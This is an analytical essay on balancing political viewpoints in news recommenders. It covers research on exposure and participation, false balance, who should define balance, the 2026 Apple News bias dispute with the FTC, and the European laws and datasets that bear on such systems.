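Diana Mutz's research suggests that if a diverse page makes its readers more tolerant, it might also make them less active in politics. In 2002 she published work on how often Americans talked about politics with people who disagreed with them. Those who did so more often could name more reasons for opposing views, and people who knew more such reasons were more tolerant of groups they disliked. But people exposed to more disagreement were also less likely to take part in politics and took longer to decide how to vote.

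Mutz offered two explanations. Good arguments on both sides can leave people unsure what they want. People may also avoid taking a public position for fear of quarrelling with friends or colleagues. Reading the news can easily cause the uncertainty, but not the fear of a quarrel. Ingrid can read a column against the flight tax without upsetting anyone, so a recommender should discourage her less than an argument at lunch would.

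Evidence since then is mixed. In 2019, Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants and found no overall relationship between meeting opposing views and taking part in politics. Heitz and colleagues cite research linking moderate amounts of opposing content to higher turnout, and participation in their own app did not differ between the groups. The experiment by Mattis and colleagues was large enough to detect a sizeable drop in participation but did not find one. A strong demobilising effect therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

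Whether a small effect would count as a loss depends on the publisher's aim. Suppose Ingrid is about to sign a petition for the flight tax, reads Marit Hansen's complaint about the cost of hospital trips, and decides to think it over first. A publisher with a participatory aim would count the missing signature as a loss, while one with a deliberative aim would count the delay as a success, because she is weighing an objection she had not considered.

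Deliberative theorists would still have reason to worry if the loss of participation were uneven. If people who read both sides became hesitant and stayed at home, the decision would be left to people who had heard only one. Mutz draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that meeting opposing views lets people correct their mistakes and understand their own position better. She adds that people accept a defeat more readily if they have heard the reasons for it. But readers who stay at home bring none of that understanding to the decision. A publisher with a deliberative aim should therefore measure participation as well as tolerance, and check which readers become less active.

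### What the experiments have hardly measured

Deliberation depends on people knowing each other's reasons, and the recommender experiments barely measure whether they do. The Swiss survey's index of political knowledge combined people's own ratings of how much they knew, how interested they were, and how capable they felt in politics. Someone could score highly without knowing a single argument against their own position. The German experiment tested more concrete knowledge, but about candidates rather than arguments.

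Mutz's surveys use a better method, which is to ask people what reasons others might have for disagreeing with them. A newspaper could ask readers to list the best arguments for and against the flight tax. People who don't know which page each reader saw could then count the distinct arguments. Richard van der Wurff took a similar approach in 2011, when he examined how many different ideas about European integration Dutch and Irish citizens had taken in. Interest in the subject and knowledge of it predicted the number of ideas better than exposure did. If the same is true of recommenders, a diverse page will mostly help readers who already follow the debate, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

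The experiments with diverse lists did not test whether people argue better, since they did not ask participants to make an argument or answer one. Pitre and Luther found that people wrote more counter-arguments after using ArguMentor, but their test had 24 participants and the tool supplied rebuttals directly.

They also provide little evidence about conversation. Heitz and colleagues put extra articles from the political centre into every diverse list so that readers would have some articles in common to discuss. In their survey, they asked how often people talked about politics with friends, but they averaged the answer with voting, signing petitions, visiting political websites and reading political blogs, so a rise in conversation could easily go unnoticed in the average. They did not ask whether people talked to anyone who disagreed with them.

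A test of these outcomes would have to be much larger than the ones so far. Aftenposten included about 58,000 subscribers in its click experiment, so a big newspaper has enough readers, but getting them to answer questions is harder. At the response rate of NU.nl's two-question survey, a newspaper would have to ask nearly 150,000 people to get 1,100 answers in each of two groups, and listing arguments takes far more effort than clicking on a scale from 1 to 5.

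## Who decides what balance means

Even a much larger experiment would test only the mix of viewpoints that its designers had chosen. Before software can balance the news about the flight tax, somebody has to settle four things:

- **Which questions are open.** Whether to tax domestic flights is open. Whether aircraft emit carbon dioxide is not.
- **Which positions count.** The call to exempt the north probably does, but an editor might hesitate over a lone columnist who wants to ban flying.
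- **How much room each position gets.**
- **Who may change these decisions**, and how readers find out.

A detector can find that ten of 60 articles call for an exemption, but that count is not a reason to show them. The media scholar Daniel Hallin described in 1986 how journalists handle the first two choices: they treat some views as shared by everybody and others as beyond discussion, and try to be balanced only about the questions in between. Reporters redraw these boundaries case by case, often without noticing. A publisher that sets a target distribution has to write the boundaries down, and a mistake then affects every reader's list at once.

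### False balance

False balance means giving a discredited position as much room as a serious one. The standard scientific example is climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, and found that about 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation, although climate scientists were far less divided. A deliberative recommender set to show two positions equally would repeat the mistake automatically.

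Telling readers about an expert consensus may not undo the effect of quoting both sides. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many members of a panel of economists agreed with various statements. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing statements that most of the economists agreed on from statements that divided them, even though they had the exact numbers.

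A moral example needs a different argument, since no body of experts can settle it. Suppose a newspaper has published 100 articles on refugees. Sixty favour admitting more, 39 favour admitting fewer, and one argues that refugees of a certain religion are lesser people without rights. Equal targets would give the last position a third of the recommendations. The inverse target, which is meant to help marginalised groups, would give it 96 per cent, because the formula gives rarer positions more weight, whatever the reason they are rare. Critical theorists don't want this result, so they need a rule that considers who is speaking and what has excluded them.

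Deliberative theorists would have a reason to exclude the article even if it were popular. Deliberation requires that everyone affected take part as an equal, and the article denies some of them that standing. This reason does not apply to the 39 articles in favour of admitting fewer refugees, because they take a position on a policy. Editors will still disagree about cases in between, such as an article that never insults refugees but proposes separate courts for them.

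### Calling a live dispute settled

The opposite mistake is to close a question too early. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after scientists had argued in the journal *Science* that a laboratory accident remained a possible origin and deserved investigation. These are different claims, but a rule against one can easily discourage discussion of the other. A recommender that set a target of zero for the "laboratory origin" viewpoint would have made the same error less visibly, because nobody receives a notice when an article ranks too low to be seen.

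Moral questions that seem settled can also reopen. In 1996, 27 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and by 2021 the figure was 70 per cent. A publisher that treated the majority view of 1996 as settled would have kept readers from hearing arguments that later persuaded many of them.

Narrow rules reduce both dangers. The publisher can treat it as settled that aircraft emit carbon dioxide, but leave open how much a tax would cut emissions and whether that reduction is worth the cost to patients. It can also write down why it considers each question settled and set a date to review the decision. The publisher still has to use judgement, but critics have something specific to dispute.

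### Editors, readers and platforms

Editors know the stories, answer for their choices under their own names, and can react within an hour when a new position appears. But editors at different newspapers tend to share assumptions, as Entman's example of the missing debate on negotiation before the Gulf War suggests. An owner can also overrule them, as the owner of the Los Angeles Times did.

Letting readers decide respects their autonomy, but those least open to opposing columns would reject them, and even readers who choose the centre with good intentions can narrow their selection. Readers also cannot ask for a position they have never heard of. Settings are better suited to deciding how much politics a person sees than which positions are on offer.

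Platforms can compare many outlets and test changes on millions of people. But they have the weakest claim to decide what balance means, because they don't report the news or answer to voters, and outsiders can rarely inspect their choices.

### Asking the public

James Meese and Kyle Herbertson propose asking a representative sample of the population. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describe how this would work in Australia:

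1. Collect every article that one large site, News.com.au, publishes in a month.
2. Describe each headline automatically, for instance by how often people look up the names in it on Wikipedia, how emotional its wording is and how surprising its combination of words.
3. Group similar articles and draw a sample from every group.
4. Have a nationally representative panel rate the sample for personal interest and for public interest, after reading a short explanation of the latter.
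5. Train a model on the ratings, so that it can score articles that nobody has rated.

The scores would then help re-rank articles. Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they wrote the paper. Their approach builds on that of the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, which polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched and uses the answers in its recommender. At Swedish Radio, journalists instead mark which public service goals a story meets.

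The proposal would give citizens a say in what counts as important, but it does not balance viewpoints, since two columns in favour of the flight tax could both score highly. The model also learns from surface features of headlines, and Meese and Herbertson acknowledge that the Wikipedia measure favours celebrities and politicians. A story about Marit Hansen's trips to hospital might therefore score low even if every panel member who read it thought it important. Meese and Herbertson intend to keep separate profiles for people with different civic priorities so that the majority does not outweigh everyone else. With a single average, a subject that concerns only the northern districts would score lower than one that mildly interests everybody in the cities.

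Unlike a survey, which records what people think before they discuss the matter, a citizens' panel gives a random selection of people evidence and lets them argue before they decide. Ireland convened a panel of 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion before the 2018 referendum. A panel could not label the day's articles, but it could meet once a year to review the written list of closed questions and the rule for allocating space. This fits deliberative theory better than any other arrangement, because people subject to the rule would have exchanged reasons about it. A panel would be slow and expensive, and a publisher could ignore its decisions unless it had promised not to.

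### The state

Governments have set rules for balance in broadcasting. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Germany's constitutional court still requires public broadcasting to reflect the range of existing opinions as fully as possible.

Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), reporting on a workshop of computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, saw "no fruitful way" to transfer such rules to news recommenders. A regulator can watch a broadcaster's programme and judge whether it represents the opinions in society, but a recommender produces a different list for each person, and its articles appear alongside much that is not journalism. Bernstein and colleagues doubt that regulators could agree on what should be diverse, in which services,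 or whether representing "existing opinions" still works as a standard.

They want the state to deal with specific obstacles, such as a monopoly over access to the news, and to support an environment in which readers can choose between several recommenders. They prefer self-regulation by media and platforms, but do not rule out law in certain cases, and want public broadcasters to develop and share new systems. These remedies spread the power to define balance but do not ensure that anybody uses it well, since several recommenders could all maximise clicks.

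The strongest reason not to let the state set the target balance is that governments are parties to the disputes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws restricting how platforms moderate posts, the US Supreme Court wrote that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance" of private expression. US officials have since taken an active interest in the balance of one news app.

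### Counting left and right on Apple News

Apple News comes installed on every iPhone, and Apple's editors choose its top stories. The Media Research Center (MRC), an American conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias, records the app's first 20 stories each morning and labels each story with its outlet's AllSides rating. In January 2026, according to MacTech (2026), 440 of the 620 stories came from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist ones and none from right-leaning ones. *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) reports that over twelve months the app carried 4,832 stories from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones, out of 6,849 from rated outlets. Google News carried 239 from right-leaning outlets out of 6,317.

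These figures depend on how raters classify a few large outlets. The Associated Press (AP) and the Wall Street Journal each supplied 54 of the January stories. The MRC counted the AP as left-leaning. AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports a score of −2.93 on a scale from −6 to +6, almost halfway to the left end. Ad Fontes Media's page on the AP lists a score of −2.59 on a scale from −42 to +42 and a rating of "Middle". The Journal counts as centrist because AllSides rates its news pages that way. Tani (2026), in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, objects that the Journal's opinion pieces, which the app features heavily, lean right.

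The table shows how the January count changes if the Associated Press is reclassified as centre and the Journal as right. The last row classifies the most visited American news sites, which the MRC used as a comparison in *92 to 16* (2026), published by its own outlet, NewsBusters.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple News, January 2026, as counted | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| The same stories after moving two outlets | 62% | 29% | 9% |
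| Apple News, twelve months | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| The 39 most visited sites with an AllSides rating | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Relabelling two outlets turns a complete absence into 54 stories, but the left still leads by seven to one. A ratio like "60 to 1" is therefore not very informative by itself, because the smaller number depends so heavily on the ratings, though the direction of the imbalance stays the same. The last row shows that if the app mirrored the most visited sites, nearly two thirds of its stories would still come from the left, and the main difference would be that about three stories in every 20 leaned right. Readership is an awkward standard too, since the MRC argues that the apps help to create it.

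AllSides made its own check over two weeks in October 2025. *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) found that 50 per cent of 166 articles came from the left, 23 per cent from the centre and 2 per cent from the right, with the rest from unrated outlets. A similar count in 2023 found 53 per cent from the left and 1 per cent from the right. The 2025 check confirms what the MRC collected, but because it uses the same ratings, it cannot show whether those ratings are accurate.

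Some critics say that the MRC misunderstands the app because users see different stories. That objection is weak for the editors' section, which is the same for everyone. It may be partly valid for a list of 20 stories, because AllSides collected only about six top stories and six trending ones a day, and stories further down may be personalised. The Post Millennial reports that Apple answered the MRC's complaint by pointing to more than 3,000 publications that users can follow or block. This does not address the complaint, because blocking a publication has no effect on the top stories.

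More importantly, nobody in the dispute has counted viewpoints. In the AllSides sample, CNN's report on the Nobel Prize in medicine and a CBS report on a hurricane both count as left-leaning. Media Bias Detector, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, scores individual articles and refuses to rank outlets. The same method could show how many of Apple's top stories take a side. It would need to cover the choice of stories as well as their wording, since an editor can favour one side by picking only events that embarrass the other. False balance also complicates outlet ratings. Public Square Magazine's *What Ratings Miss about the Associated Press Bias* (2026) relays the argument that raters can see partisan bias when an outlet is only refusing to treat unequal claims as equal.

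Weinzierl and Mastrine leave open whether Apple should offer a broader range, which they call a philosophical or ethical question, but the officials who used the count took a position on it.

### From measure to instrument

On 11 February 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The FTC's notice of the letter sets out three conditions under which a company that promotes or suppresses news because of its viewpoint may break the law:

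- The practice contradicts the company's terms of service.
- Consumers reasonably expect something else, so that staying silent about the favouritism misleads them.
- It causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

Ferguson conceded that the agency cannot make a company curate news by ideology, and the Associated Press' *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026) quotes his disclaimer in its title. The case is therefore formally about whether Apple was honest with its customers. It looks weak because the letter cites no particular term that Apple broke, as Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* (2026) notes, and Tani reads the terms as promising users no particular result.

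A weak legal case can still put pressure on Apple. Eight days later, Senator Marsha Blackburn sent Cook five questions, including a request for Apple's internal data on the political spread of its stories. Blackburn (2026) bases the letter on the January count. The app had carried no right-leaning story among the 20 the MRC counts each day for 99 days, then carried eight in February. In March it carried five, all from Fox News, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March* (2026). Tani reports that Apple had earlier added the Daily Mail to its British service after the newspaper complained to regulators there. On 30 November, the MRC's president, David Bozell, wrote to the FTC asking it to investigate further, according to Cornelio's *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (2026). Neither the agency nor Congress appears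 to have done more than send letters.

Apple could most easily end the complaints by adding four Fox News stories a day about weather and sport. That would raise the right-leaning share to 20 per cent without showing readers any new arguments. Any target that officials enforce by counting outlets would encourage this response. Bozell has also offered to suggest publications to Apple, according to The Washington Times (2026), which would let a party to the dispute both do the counting and propose the correction.

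The same agency has treated a different rating company as a threat. NewsGuard scores news sites for reliability and gave the conservative broadcaster Newsmax 20 points out of 100 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merged, the FTC made them agree not to use such ratings. According to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, the first draft lacked this condition, and Newsmax had asked for one that covered NewsGuard. NewsGuard (2026) sued the agency on 6 February, five days before the letter to Apple, arguing that the condition punishes it for its opinions. The FTC later withdrew a sweeping demand for NewsGuard's documents, and the dispute over the merger condition reached a federal appeals court.

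So one set of ratings supported an official warning, while the agency kept an advertising company from buying another set. The MRC's *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* (Moon, 2026) goes further, calling both raters leftist and treating the apps' preference for outlets that the raters consider reliable as more evidence of bias. By that reasoning, a good reliability score counts against an outlet. A publisher can reduce this risk by stating its target for balance before anyone measures it, and by publishing results under more than one rating scheme.

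### What European rules require

European law regulates how platforms recommend without prescribing a mix of viewpoints. The main rules are recent.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | February 2024 | Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and any options for changing them |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | August 2023 | The largest platforms must offer at least one option that does not use profiling |
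| European Media Freedom Act, Article 3 | November 2024 | States must respect people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media |
| European Media Freedom Act, most other rules | August 2025 | Among others, public broadcasters must offer a plurality of information and opinions impartially |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 20 | May 2027 | People may change the default settings of devices and interfaces that control access to audio and video services |

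The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines the largest platforms as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first of these platforms also had to comply with Article 27 from August 2023. A newspaper that recommends only its own articles is not a platform under the Act because it does not store content on behalf of users, so neither provision applies to the page that Ingrid reads.

The option without profiling can consist of the newest or the most popular posts. It doesn't have to be balanced, and may be less balanced than the profiled feed. On X, for example, conservative posts made up a smaller share of the political posts that Democrats saw in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. The DSA comes closest to addressing viewpoint diversity by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to media pluralism every year, but it lets them choose the measures.

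The Media Freedom Act does more to protect a range of independent outlets than the range of views each person sees. Its rule on opinions applies to public broadcasters and does not say how much room each opinion should get. The Act also requires the largest platforms to give media companies their reasons, and normally 24 hours to reply, before restricting content for breaking the platform's terms. This protects publishers from removal but not from being ranked low in ordinary recommendations.

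The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, goes further in its guidance. In its 2018 recommendation on media pluralism, it asks states to encourage platforms and media to improve people's "effective exposure" to the broadest possible diversity of media content. In its 2023 guidelines on AI in journalism, it stresses that news organisations should use such systems in line with their editorial values. Neither text is binding or specifies what share each viewpoint should get.

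### Inferring a reader's politics

The law limits what a recommender may know about its readers more strictly than what it may show them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, data that reveal political opinions are a special category that companies may not process unless an exception applies. For a news recommender, the realistic exception is the reader's explicit consent, since a general interest in improving the service is not enough.

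An inference can count as sensitive data even if the reader never stated an opinion. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that the special protection for sensitive data therefore applied. A score that places Ingrid near a "solid liberal", as the method of Earl and colleagues would, almost certainly reveals a political opinion, unlike a record that she likes skiing. National exemptions for journalism may cover some of what newsrooms do with data, but probably not the profiling of subscribers.

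This affects some designs more than others. The Swiss app asked volunteers about their politics, so consent was part of the study. A recommender that looks for arguments Ingrid has not met, or estimates how far from her own views she will read, needs a political profile of her and therefore her consent. People who consent may already be more open than those who refuse. Publishers that want to avoid the legal risk have a reason to show every reader the same positions instead of challenging each one individually.

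### Data for building the software

Developers outside newsrooms also lack articles with viewpoint labels. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) counted 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. Of these, 98 used a single dataset, the 2019 logs from Microsoft's MSN News. None of the four main public datasets labels the perspectives in its articles. Only the Danish one includes full texts, and by May 2025 the web links in the Microsoft data no longer worked. About 30 per cent of the Microsoft articles are news, and the rest cover subjects such as sport and food. The Danish publisher chose weeks without an election for its dataset, although a democratic recommender matters most during elections.

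Researchers therefore test what the data allow, which is mostly how well a system predicts clicks. In a 2024 competition on the Danish data, the organisers invited entrants to consider wider aims but ranked them by accuracy, and every entry optimised only for accuracy.

European data laws do little to fill the gap. The Data Governance Act exempts public broadcasters from its rules on reusing public data, and the Data Act mainly covers data from connected devices and requests for data from public authorities. The DSA lets researchers obtain data to study the risks that large platforms pose, but probably not to build alternatives. In 2022 the European Commission offered eight million euros for a shared "media data space", which could set common formats for metadata, including labels for viewpoints. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek doubt that pooling click data would be enough, because readers behave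 differently on each site.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that states should help to create datasets for news recommendation. The European Convention on Human Rights makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity, and governments already meet this duty through subsidies, limits on media ownership and public broadcasters. Commercial publishers gain little from giving away good data. Public broadcasters have varied content, their own recommenders and a democratic mission, so van Drunen and Vrijenhoek would like them to publish datasets, alone or through the European Broadcasting Union.

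Supporting datasets of news labelled by viewpoint seems the most practical way for a state to help, since they would allow many definitions of diversity without enforcing one. But somebody would have to write the list of viewpoints, and a popular dataset can turn its list into a standard, as Microsoft's data did for clicks. Several datasets from different countries and years would reduce that danger, and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek recommend them because public debates differ. Their list of useful information also includes readers' political leanings, which would make the law on sensitive data apply again. A broadcaster could start by publishing articles that several people have labelled by viewpoint, and leave out readers' politics.
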